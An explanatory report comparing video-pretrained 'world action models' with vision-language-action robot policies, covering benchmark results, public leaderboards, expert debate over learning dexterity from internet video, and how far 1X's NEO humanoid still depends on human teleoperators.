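NVIDIA's test of DreamZero is the most relevant to NEO, because half of the tasks were missing from the robot data. Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with Pi-0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6. They trained all the models on the same set of about 500 hours of teleoperation with a two-armed robot, the AgiBot G1, using the same batch size and number of training steps.

Each VLA had two versions in the comparison. One started from a vision-language model that had not been trained on robot data. The other started from the developers' released model, which had already been trained on thousands of hours of recordings of various robots. DreamZero started from Wan, so its only robot data was the shared 500 hours.

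The tests used rooms and objects that weren't in the recordings. Each model made 80 attempts at ten familiar tasks and 80 at ten new ones. A task counted as familiar if the recordings showed the same motion with the same type of object. For a model trained on folding a red shirt, folding a black one was familiar, but folding socks was new. The new tasks included ironing, untying shoelaces and shaking hands.

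| Robot and tasks | DreamZero, average progress | Best VLA with earlier robot training | VLAs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot G1, familiar tasks | 62.2% | 27.4% | Near zero |
| AgiBot G1, new tasks | 39.5% | 16.3% | Under 1% |
| Franka arm, new tasks | 49% | 33% | – |

These figures measure progress, which gives credit for part of a task. Success requires all of it. If attempt $i$ completes $k_i$ of a task's $K$ stages, then over $N$ attempts

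$$\text{progress} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{k_i}{K}, \qquad \text{success} = \frac{\text{number of attempts with } k_i = K}{N}.$$

A robot that packs nine of ten fruits on every attempt makes 90 percent progress and never succeeds.

Progress and success differ widely in the results for the Franka, a single-armed robot for which the team trained on the public DROID recordings. DreamZero made 49 percent progress on new tasks but fully succeeded in only nine of 40 attempts, or 22.5 percent. Success matters more to someone who wants a shirt ironed. GR00T N1.6 succeeded five times and Pi-0.5 three times, although Pi-0.5 made slightly more progress than GR00T. The difference between nine successes and five could easily be due to chance.

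Partial credit probably inflated the VLAs' scores. Ye and colleagues noticed that the pretrained VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was, which earned them some credit on tasks they had no chance of finishing. DreamZero sometimes did this too. When it should have opened an oven first, it generated a video of the arm picking up the bread, and the real arm then got stuck at the oven door with the bread in its gripper. NEO's tendency to lift the whole tissue box looks similar.

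DreamZero's lead on the AgiBot is too large to dismiss, but its advantages included size as well as video pretraining. It has 14 billion parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for Pi-0.5. The near-zero scores of the VLAs without earlier robot training are also odd, since 500 hours of recordings ought to be enough to learn to put fruit on a plate. Ye and colleagues think that VLAs need many repetitions of each task, which this varied data didn't provide. NVIDIA's way of training them may also have been poorly suited to the data.

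Further training on demonstrations of a single task closed most of the gap. DreamZero and the pretrained VLAs then performed about equally well at folding shirts (33 hours of demonstrations) and clearing tables (40 hours), but DreamZero stayed well ahead at packing fruit (12 hours). This fits the idea that video pretraining matters most when demonstrations are scarce, but the evidence is weak because there were only three tasks and ten attempts at each.

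### Adding video without motor commands

1X is betting that a robot can learn from video that contains no motor commands. Ye and colleagues tested this idea by filming nine of the ten new tasks, eight times each. One set of videos showed people and lasted 12 minutes in total, and the other showed a different two-armed robot and lasted 20 minutes. The researchers then trained DreamZero further on an equal mix of these videos and its original robot recordings, using the videos only to teach it to predict the next images.

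Average progress on the nine tasks rose from 38.3 percent to 54.3 with the films of people and to 55.4 with the films of the robot. In relative terms, the gains are

$$\frac{54.3 - 38.3}{38.3} \approx 42\%, \qquad \frac{55.4 - 38.3}{38.3} \approx 45\%.$$

An ordinary VLA learns by imitating recorded movements, so it couldn't have used these films unless someone first estimated the movements in them. The video model has an advantage here because it doesn't need that step, and each film of a person lasted only about ten seconds.

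The size of the gain is uncertain. The standard errors are between 7.6 and 10.4 percentage points, so a rise of 16 points could be chance if the results were independent. They aren't quite independent because all versions attempted the same tasks, and a task-by-task comparison would be more sensitive. The comparison is also with the original DreamZero, not with a version that had the same extra training on robot recordings alone. The films showed exactly the tasks in the test, which is closer to a NEO owner filming a chore than to a model learning to iron from general internet video.

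### Larger models and more varied data

In smaller experiments, Ye and colleagues changed one thing at a time. They used about an eighth of the usual training and tested only easy tasks, such as moving fruit and wiping up spills.

DreamZero made 50 percent progress when trained on 500 hours of varied recordings, but only 33 percent when trained on 500 hours covering 70 tasks, each repeated many times with the objects in similar positions. The team thinks this is because the video model can already predict roughly what should happen, so the robot data mainly has to teach which movement goes with which change in the picture, and that requires many different movements.

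Model size made an even bigger difference. A version with 5 billion parameters made 21 percent progress, compared with 50 percent for the version with 14 billion. The smaller model more often generated events that couldn't happen, and the robot then acted on them.

The team also built VLAs of both sizes, and both scored zero. The arms often hovered near an object without touching it. Ye and colleagues conclude that a larger model doesn't solve the VLAs' difficulty with varied data, but the test can't show whether size helps at all, because neither model scored above zero.

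### LingBot-VA against Pi-0.5

Li and colleagues at Robbyant ran their own comparison of LingBot-VA and Pi-0.5 on six physical tasks, including making breakfast, inserting tubes and folding clothes. They trained both models on the same 50 demonstrations of each task and gave each model 20 trials per task, with the objects in the same starting positions. LingBot-VA succeeded in 59.2 percent of trials (71 of 120) and Pi-0.5 in 39.2 percent (47 of 120), a gap that chance is unlikely to explain.

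Average progress was 79.2 percent for LingBot-VA and 65.4 percent for Pi-0.5. These figures aren't comparable with DreamZero's because Li and colleagues at Robbyant count only the stages that a robot completes before its first failure. A robot that drops the first of ten fruits and packs the other nine would score 90 percent in NVIDIA's fruit test but zero under Robbyant's rule.

LingBot-VA also has a memory, whereas Pi-0.5 works from the present scene. In the plate-wiping task and another test of memory, LingBot-VA always succeeded and Pi-0.5 succeeded about half the time. Memory probably also helps with long tasks such as making breakfast, and it does not depend on web video.

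The other big difference is robot data, since LingBot-VA was trained on 16,000 hours of it before training on the demonstrations. Results on RoboTwin, a benchmark of simulated two-armed tasks, suggest how much this mattered. On the easier setting, LingBot-VA succeeded in 92.0 percent of trials, Pi-0.5 in 82.7 percent, and a version of LingBot-VA that started from plain Wan in 80.6 percent. On three-step tasks, Pi-0.5 scored 78.6 percent and the version that started from plain Wan scored 67.6 percent.

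In this simulation, a model trained only on video before the demonstrations did almost as well overall as Pi-0.5, which had learned from a great deal of robot data. The video-only model did worse than Pi-0.5 on longer tasks. LingBot-VA's lead came from adding robot data.

LingBot-VA's poor results without video generation also don't show whether learning from video helps. Both versions in that experiment started from Wan, so it tested only whether generating video helps.

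If video pretraining mainly replaces demonstrations, its advantage should shrink as demonstrations are added. Li and colleagues found this in simulation, where LingBot-VA's lead in task progress fell from 10.3 points with the fewest demonstrations to 3.4 with the most. On the physical breakfast task, however, the lead grew from 15.6 points with ten demonstrations to 24.0 with 50.

LingBot-VA 2.0 averaged 93.6 percent across RoboTwin's easier and harder settings, compared with 92.2 for the first version and 79.8 for Pi-0.5. Zhang and colleagues at Robbyant also report that it beat both on four physical tasks, with 20 demonstrations of each. It learned from web video and thousands of hours each of robot recordings and egocentric video, but the team didn't test a version without the web video.

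The researchers tested their claim that ordinary video compression is a poor basis for control. They trained two small models from scratch that differed only in the network that compresses the images. The model with Wan's network succeeded in 78.0 percent of the easier trials, and the model with the researchers' own network succeeded in 86.6 percent. On easier three-step tasks, the success rates were 67.2 and 92.0 percent, respectively. This is good evidence that, at least in small models, a network built to reproduce pixels loses information needed for robot control.

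### An outside test with altered scenes

Both of those companies tested their own models. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models that other organizations had developed. The team, mostly from Huawei, altered two sets of simulated tasks, for example by changing the lighting, adding noise to the images, moving objects or rewording the instruction.

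LingBot-VA succeeded in 74.2 percent of trials on the altered two-armed tasks, and Cosmos Policy succeeded in 82.2 percent on the altered single-armed tasks. World action models generally performed well despite noise and changes in lighting and layout. Pi-0.5 was as robust on some tasks, and the researchers say that VLAs trained on varied enough data can match or even beat world action models.

All the models were tested the same way but trained differently. Pi-0.5 was trained on data from several kinds of robot, questions about web images, and examples of planning. Cosmos Policy started as a video model and was then trained directly on demonstrations of the tasks. Cosmos Policy did well without any broad robot training, so its result is stronger evidence for video pretraining than LingBot-VA's. The researchers consider this simpler training the main advantage of world action models.

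Zhang and colleagues at Huawei also tested hybrids, which are VLAs that learn to predict some aspect of the future as an extra task. Their robustness fell between that of ordinary VLAs and that of world action models. Every world action model took at least 4.8 times as long as Pi-0.5 for each step of computation.

### Public rankings

*RoboArena* ranks robot policies using physical trials that the models' developers don't control. Evaluators, originally at seven academic institutions, choose a task, run two policies on the same kind of robot arm without knowing which is which, and record which one they prefer. Each policy's score is calculated from many of these comparisons, much as chess ratings are calculated from games.

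In April 2026, DreamZero reportedly had 1750 points and Pi-0.5 had 1622. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 128 points means that evaluators would prefer DreamZero in about

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-128/400}} \approx 68\%$$

of comparisons. DreamZero's robot data for this arm came only from DROID, so it led a policy with far more robot training. Because the evaluators were independent and the tests blind, this is some of the best evidence in favour of a video backbone, though DreamZero is also about four times as large as Pi-0.5.

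By June the ranking had become less clear. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a post by a robotics researcher formerly at Meta, describes several world action models near the top, but also a Chinese VLA called Spirit that was competing for first place based on few trials. Some volunteer evaluation teams weren't completing all their assigned comparisons, which could distort the scores. The organizers now mark policies with few evaluations. The post finds no clear winner across rankings and says Pi-0.5 has stayed competitive largely because of its tens of thousands of hours of good robot data.

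NVIDIA publishes a separate ranking for RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks that consist mostly of picking and placing. On 5 December 2026 it included these results, as success rates:

| Policy | Type | Parameters | All tasks | Complex tasks | Visual tasks | Procedural tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 8 billion | 49.2% | 32.4% | 40.7% | 43.6% |
| Praxis-1 | World action model | 27.3 billion | 46.2% | 40.0% | 38.3% | 40.0% |
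| Pi-0.5 | VLA | 3.3 billion | 28.0% | 13.5% | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| DreamZero | World action model | 14 billion | 25.7% | 14.1% | 17.5% | 26.4% |
| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 3 billion | 7.2% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.7% |

The VLAs in these comparisons range from very poor to slightly better than Praxis-1, so a developer can make a world action model look good or bad by choosing which VLA to compare it with. The three-point gap between BiMind and Praxis-1 could be due to chance, even with 1,200 episodes each, and so could Praxis-1's lead on complex tasks. The two models also differ in size, robot data and design, so their similar scores don't show that video pretraining is useless.

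The last two columns offer evidence about what policies learn from each kind of pretraining. Visual tasks depend on recognizing things such as colour and size, and procedural tasks depend on knowing how to handle an object, such as by turning it over or stacking it. Pi-0.5 did clearly better than DreamZero on the visual tasks, as expected if policies learn recognition from images and text. DreamZero did better on the procedural tasks, as expected if policies learn movement from video, but that gap is small enough to be chance. In the newer pair, BiMind scored higher than Praxis-1 on both kinds of task, so the pattern doesn't hold there.

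AMP1 led RoboLab, succeeding in 86.0 percent of episodes. NVIDIA lists it as an agent based on a language model, so it is neither kind of policy. Unlike most of the other entries, it also receives depth images, which 1X has proposed as a remedy for NEO's missed grasps.

Two policies in NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* allow a fairer comparison of model sizes, since both come from the Cosmos 3 family and were trained further on DROID. On RoboLab, the 16-billion-parameter policy succeeded in 36.8 percent of episodes and the 4-billion-parameter policy in 22.9 percent. "Video pretraining" has become a loose label. For example, the training data for Cosmos 3 included 767 million images and 8 million samples of actions as well as 348 million videos.

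NVIDIA says that RoboLab's ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's, but DreamZero was ahead of Pi-0.5 on real arms in April and is slightly behind it in RoboLab's simulation. *AnyRank* (2026), which presents a method for ranking policies from a series of trials, suggests how both can be true. In its test with seven RoboArena policies, scores from a video simulator correlated well with real results as long as the set included one very weak policy, but they were little help in ordering the other six. Running 20 real trials per policy, as many as Robbyant ran for each of its tasks, was also little help.

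### The same data for both kinds of model

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of the starting model. The team, led from Tsinghua University, trained a VLA and a world action model on the same recordings, with the same movement format and number of training steps. They used about 350 hours of robot data, some of it simulated, and up to 1,850 hours of egocentric video. Unlike 1X, they also gave the models the tracked positions of people's hands, so even the VLA could learn movements from the human video.

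After further training on demonstrations, each model attempted 24 simulated tasks ten times. The world action model succeeded in 45.4 percent of trials and the VLA in 43.8 percent, a difference of four trials out of 240. Neither model had any robot training before the study, so the VLA's result shows that a vision-language model can learn to control a robot without first training on thousands of hours of robot data. This makes it less likely that the near-zero scores in NVIDIA's test reflect a general limit of VLAs.

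The VLA got about the same result with a much smaller backbone, which had 4 billion parameters compared with the video backbone's 14 billion. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the video backbone with a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan, the model had trouble using additional human video to improve its predictions of movement. This agrees with DreamZero's results on size. But the smaller Wan also compresses images more heavily, with each cell covering four times as many pixel positions according to NVIDIA, so the number of parameters may not fully explain the result.

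Yuan and colleagues conclude from the error in predicted wrist positions that VLAs gain more than world action models from additional human video. As the human data grew from 1 to 100 percent of the total, that error fell by 20.2 percent for the VLA and 18.8 percent for the world action model on recordings from a real robot, and by 14.6 and 9.6 percent on simulated ones. The VLA had no such advantage in success rate, which rose by 5.5 points for the VLA and 5.8 for the world action model. The world action model's predictions also remained more accurate overall.

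The team suggests that a VLA can ignore the visual difference between a human hand and a robot's because it only outputs movements, while a world action model can't because it also has to predict what the hand will look like. Measurements inside the networks fit this explanation. With more human video, the VLA's internal features for people and robots became more alike, while those of the world action model showed no consistent change.

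Both models in the study had demonstrations of the simulated tasks, so the near tie doesn't show how they would compare on tasks that no robot had demonstrated, which is a large gap for assessing NEO. NVIDIA's experiment, where DreamZero had its widest relative lead on such tasks, remains the main evidence about them. Where demonstrations exist, VLAs have done well against video-based models. In the towel-folding test by Fast-WAM's developers, for example, Pi-0.5 beat all of their own video-based models.

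Both kinds of model predicted movements less accurately when Yuan and colleagues cut each caption to one verb and one object. This supports 1X's decision to write longer captions, and shows that the benefit isn't specific to video models. *SWAM* (2026), which studies only world action models, found that detailed descriptions helped its models keep the link between words and video while they learned to output movements, and that this made their control generalize better. Some of the benefit of video pretraining may therefore depend on how carefully developers add the robot data afterwards.

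In *EgoStudy*, more human video made both models better at predicting where the wrist should go, but neither improved consistently at predicting how the wrist should turn or what the fingers should do. Yuan and colleagues suspect that errors in hand tracking hide small finger movements, and that human and robot fingers need different adjustments to keep hold of an object. 1X's generator doesn't use hand tracking, so the first problem may not affect it, but the second applies to any robot that learns from people, including a NEO with 25 joints in each hand.

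## What observers made of learning physical skill from internet video

Few outside experts have publicly assessed the 1X World Model. Most commentary on it repeats 1X's claims. Humanoid.guide mostly does the same in *1X says NEO is “starting to learn on its own”*, then asks whether the system will work "outside curated demos". Researchers have said much more about the general approach, but nearly all have a stake in it. They build video models, sell humanoids, or sell robots that compete with humanoids for investment.

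### Do video models already know how things move?

Eric Jang joined 1X, then named Halodi Robotics, in 2022 and left days after the January release. He counts video models among a handful of deep-learning tools that generalize far better than expected. He says 1X bet on them because the data they learn from looks a lot like what a robot has to learn. Jang helped make that bet, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. His departure isn't evidence against it, since he also described the World Model as part of a realistic path to a working product.

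In *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* (John, 2026), Yilun Du of Harvard, who led the work on UniPi, says that "language contains little direct information about how the physical world behaves", whereas internet video contains a great deal. To predict the next second of a video, a model has to predict where the objects will go. Du adds that animals developed motor control over hundreds of millions of years without language. John wrote the article for the Harvard institute where Du works, and it quotes no sceptics.

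The contrast with language is a little unfair to VLAs, which start from models trained on pictures as well as text. The evolutionary argument is that animals learned to move without needing language. But it also weakens the case for video, because animals learned by moving, with bodies that could feel what they touched, rather than by watching.

NVIDIA's review lists one more hypothesized benefit of video pretraining, that video keeps a robot policy from overfitting. Robot datasets are small, so a large network can come close to memorizing them, and learning to predict video at the same time may prevent this. DreamZero and Fast-WAM both worked best when they learned video prediction alongside movement, which fits the idea. But the reviewer says that all these hypotheses are supported by intuition, simulations and a few early results on real robots, not by clean matched comparisons. *EgoStudy*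 is the closest to such a comparison so far, and the two kinds of model almost tied in it.

The same reviewer still expects world action models to become the second main way of building general robot policies, alongside VLAs, and thinks a hybrid will probably win. NVIDIA develops both kinds of model and sells the chips that run them, so it stands to gain whichever prevails. This makes the reviewer's caution about video more credible than it would be from a company selling only one kind.

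Vincent Sitzmann of MIT, whose group developed Diffusion Forcing, a training method that lets a video model keep generating frames without the picture breaking down into noise, is also enthusiastic. In an interview for *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* (Woods, 2026), he called video models the first glimpse of a universal simulator. But he also said that "the model just outputs pixels, and pixels don't control a robot."

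1X handles this with an inverse dynamics model. Sitzmann's group tried a different approach, called the Large Video Planner. Given a picture of a desk and an instruction to pick up the mug, for example, it generates a video of a person doing so. Another program tracks the hand in the video and maps its path onto a robot. The video model doesn't have to learn what the robot looks like, as 1X's did, but another part of the system still has to account for the difference between the hand and the robot. Sitzmann regards the project as a first step.

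The gap he describes may be narrower than it sounds, at least for simple tabletop tasks. In *RoboWM-Bench*, movements extracted from videos of real successes nearly always worked, unlike those from generated clips. So video can be used to control a robot fairly well if it shows the right movements and everything that matters is visible.

Sitzmann worries more about memory. He compares video models to goldfish, because they forget whatever leaves the picture. In a Minecraft world generated by such a model, a player can turn away from a mountain, turn back, and find it gone. The equivalent for NEO would be shutting a cup in a cupboard and losing track of it a minute later. More video of the same kind won't necessarily fix this, and Sitzmann thinks it will take new architectures.

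### Does a humanlike body let human video transfer directly?

1X argues that NEO can use what a video model learned from people because NEO is built like a person. The company cites the robot's proportions and the way it yields on contact. It also says that NEO's friction, inertia and contact behaviour often match human motion closely enough for the model's predictions to hold. It concludes that how people handle objects in the videos will "translate directly" to NEO, and that "what the model can visualize, NEO usually can do."

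The robotics company Figure makes much the same argument for its own humanoids, and Sitzmann considers human video one of the main reasons to build humanoids at all. 1X and Figure both sell humanoids. Sitzmann doesn't appear to, but he presents this as a reason to build them, not as a measured result.

The part about yielding is easy to make concrete. Suppose a clip places NEO's finger $\delta$ millimetres too deep, so that the motors try to push it into a solid object. The finger then presses with a force of about

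$$F = k\,\delta,$$

where $k$ is its stiffness. With a stiff finger, at 10 newtons per millimetre, an error of two millimetres produces 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. With a soft one, at 0.5 newtons per millimetre, the same error produces one newton, the weight of a small apple. Generated clips are often wrong by more than two millimetres, so a robot that follows them had better be soft.

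But a robot hand doesn't need a human shape to be soft. A two-fingered gripper with soft pads and a yielding wrist will tolerate the same errors.

The effect of a robot's shape is harder to assess, because nobody has run the same video model on a humanoid hand and a gripper with matched data. The limited evidence suggests that a human shape isn't necessary. Du's group showed a robot with a simple gripper placing a screwdriver on a case and picking up a bottle of hand sanitizer in response to prompts. DreamZero completed some new tasks with a Franka arm and gripper. On its two-armed robot, it gained about as much from videos of people as from videos of another robot. If a close match between bodies mattered a great deal, the videos of the other robot should probably have helped more, though the measurements were too rough to rule that out.

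NVIDIA's toaster test with Veo 3.1 somewhat supports 1X's side. Veo turned the gripper into a four-fingered hand, presumably because hands do most of the manipulating in its training videos. Developers of a gripper robot have to train that tendency away, while NEO's developers have less to correct because their clips should show something close to a hand.

"Directly" is still too strong, because 1X needed hundreds of hours of robot recordings after training on human video. "Usually" is also too strong, because NEO failed to pull out a tissue more than half the time, even with the best of eight clips. In *EgoStudy*, more human video did not consistently help with the fingers, where a humanlike hand should be most useful.

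By July, 1X was making a broader case for hands, saying in its post on NEO's new ones that a two-fingered gripper limits developers to picking, placing and pushing "forever". The roboticist Rodney Brooks would answer that the gripper is at least durable. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, points out that two parallel fingers have been the standard robot hand since the 1960s. One German manufacturer alone sells more than 1,000 varieties. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers since then, but he says none has been strong and durable enough for real industrial work. 1X says its finger assemblies have now been through millions of test cycles. That is the right kind of evidence, though it comes from 1X's own tests.

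### Can a robot learn dexterity from video that records no touch?

Brooks's main objection is to the data. His essay is about Figure and Tesla, which had both announced that they would train humanoids on video of people at work. The essay came out four months before the 1X World Model, so it doesn't discuss that model. Brooks has built humanoids, at MIT and at Rethink Robotics. His present company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has reason to want the humanoid companies to be wrong. He is open about this, and says that investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are about to take over.

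He begins with the successes that the humanoid companies hope to repeat. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from enormous datasets, but in each case people had already found a good way to record the signal. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Cameras preserve what a viewer needs to understand a scene, and writing does something similar for language. Nobody has developed a standard way to record what a fingertip feels and play it back to someone else, so there is no internet-sized archive of touch to learn from.

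Brooks then argues that dexterity depends on touch. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In a second video, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and needs about four times as long. A human hand has around 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks concludes that visual data alone "can't possibly be enough" for a robot to learn dexterity.

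The match experiment suggests that losing fingertip sensation makes fine work slow and clumsy, which is a weaker claim than the one it is used to support. The woman did eventually light the match, and she could still see and feel the forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. But she also had a lifetime of practice with feeling in her fingers. A robot trained on video has never had that, so the experiment may understate what such a robot lacks.

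A simple calculation shows what a camera misses. To lift a glass of mass $m$ between two fingertips, each finger has to press with a force $N$ that satisfies

$$2\mu N \ge mg,$$

where $\mu$ is the friction between finger and glass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 300-gram glass and a friction of 0.6, each finger has to press with about 2.5 newtons. If the glass is wet and the friction drops to 0.2, it takes about 7.4. The two grasps look nearly identical on video, because glass doesn't visibly give. A person notices the slip and squeezes harder.

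Video is sometimes more informative, since a shirt visibly creases when someone presses on it. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks's whom the essay quotes, says folding laundry has gone comparatively well for robots because the fingers only have to open and close, the camera shows whether they have hold of the cloth, and an error of one to three centimetres does little harm. Holson was describing robots that learn from teleoperation, whose operators feel little or nothing of what the robot touches. The objection therefore applies to VLAs as much as to video models, and it doesn't support going back to teleoperation as most companies practise it.

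NEO's two complete failures in January, drawing a smiley and pouring cereal, both look like tasks where touch would help. A pen has to press on the paper with a small, steady force. If NEO's arm is as soft as in the earlier example, pressing with one newton means aiming the pen two millimetres below the paper's surface. A clip can't show that aim point, because the pen stops at the paper. A person pouring cereal feels the box get lighter and the contents shift, and tilts the box back before too much comes out.

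But the lack of touch may not explain these failures. Depth errors alone could leave the pen in the air or jam it into the table, and because NEO was working in open loop, it couldn't react to the flow of cereal, even though the flow is visible. NEO also had some success at brief ironing and scrubbing, which involve steady contact. 1X hasn't reported a test in which the robot keeps using its camera during the task but still has no touch, which would show how much of the failure was due to missing touch.

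1X has since conceded Brooks's central point without mentioning him, writing in the July post that "vision alone is insufficient for many tasks", particularly with objects that are small, transparent, soft or partly hidden. The new hands have touch-sensing skin and joints that sense force. Many robot hands use gears with ratios of 100 to 1 or more, and friction in the gears absorbs most of the force from the fingertips before it reaches the motor. 1X uses ratios between about 5 to 1 and 15 to 1, so the motor can detect a push on the finger.

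Supporters of video have always held a similar position. Du says his robots mostly work in scenes where little changes, and that handling differences in weight remains to be explored. Sitzmann's group is looking for ways to have robots learn from touch and from their own curiosity, as toddlers do. So the two sides mainly disagree about how much a robot can do before it needs touch, and where the touch data will come from.

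Internet video doesn't record touch. However many hours of it 1X's generator trains on, the readings from NEO's skin will have to come from robots like NEO, so video saves less data collection than it would if touch weren't needed. Brooks prefers a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from their own, and moves the robot's fingers by moving their own. The robot hand records what it touches, and the wearer feels some of the resistance in the joints. These recordings would be richer than ordinary teleoperation data, but a person still has to make each one.

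Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. Most policies map current sensor readings to immediate actions, but he thinks people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. A later version of the 1X system might work similarly, using the generated clip as the plan and feedback from NEO's fingertips to correct the grip.

Brooks expects profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away, so it is too early to check his prediction. Tesla, one of his two targets, is behind schedule for now. Elon Musk told investors in October that the robot's hands, durability and AI all still needed work (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). He said the hands wear out because fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and don't heal as skin does. Brooks's argument is different, and closer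 to Tesla's plan for the AI, which is to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks themselves.

### How far NEO still depends on people

Comments on 1X itself have come mostly from journalists and mostly concern NEO as a product, so they aren't tests of the World Model. In autumn 2025, before the January release, 1X invited Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal to spend time with the robot. The Irish Times (2025) reports that she saw it do nothing autonomously. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled every action, including its speech. According to the Russian magazine Компьютерра's article *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), NEO put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and fetched water from the fridge that day.

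1X openly sells remote control as a feature called Expert Mode. The owner picks a chore and a time in an app, and an employee does the chore through the robot while the company records it as training data. Børnich said that operators would do much of the work at first and that early buyers had to accept being seen through the cameras. Owners can have people blurred out and mark rooms as off limits, and a ring on the robot's head lights up during a session.

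Компьютерра calls collecting data in homes the most honest route to a real household robot, arguing that homes vary too much for simulators and that the experience can only be collected there. That may be right, but internet video was supposed to make this kind of data collection less necessary. 1X said in July that it could make 10,000 hands in 2026, enough for 5,000 robots. If each owner booked one hour of Expert Mode a week, 1X would collect 5,000 hours of household teleoperation every week, more than ten times all the robot data behind the January system. If NEO then learned to scrub dishes well, it would be very hard to tell how much of that skill came from web video.

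1X also has a financial reason to want its robots to work without operators. If an operator costs $25 an hour, the $499 monthly subscription covers about 20 hours of their time, or 40 minutes a day, and leaves nothing to cover the cost of the robot.

Assessments of NEO had changed little by the summer. In February, Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2026) said that NEO "still needs help". In July, after an early look at the new hands, WIRED described the fingers as "freaky fast". 钟, citing WIRED's report that the demonstration was partly preprogrammed or remote-controlled, considers 1X clearly behind Figure, whose robot had washed dishes autonomously earlier in the year. 钟 thinks 1X's real selling point is a gentle body with a human as backup. The Next Web's *Home robots already walk* (2026) found the hands the most convincing part of the product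 and asked 1X to show NEO completing an entire ordinary chore on its own.

It isn't clear that NEO's customers would be using the World Model, so none of this is evidence of how well the model works. The January system ran on several GPUs in a server. Компьютерра says that NEO makes basic decisions on a chip in its own body and can open doors, fetch things and switch on lights out of the box. A smaller policy might handle all of those tasks.

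It also isn't clear whether any customer has a NEO at home yet. 1X planned its first deliveries for 2026. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, a Polish article from July, expected the robot in American homes towards the end of the year, with operators in control at first. An article in Компьютерра on 25 October mentions only orders and planned deliveries, although its headline announced that humanoids had finally arrived in people's flats.
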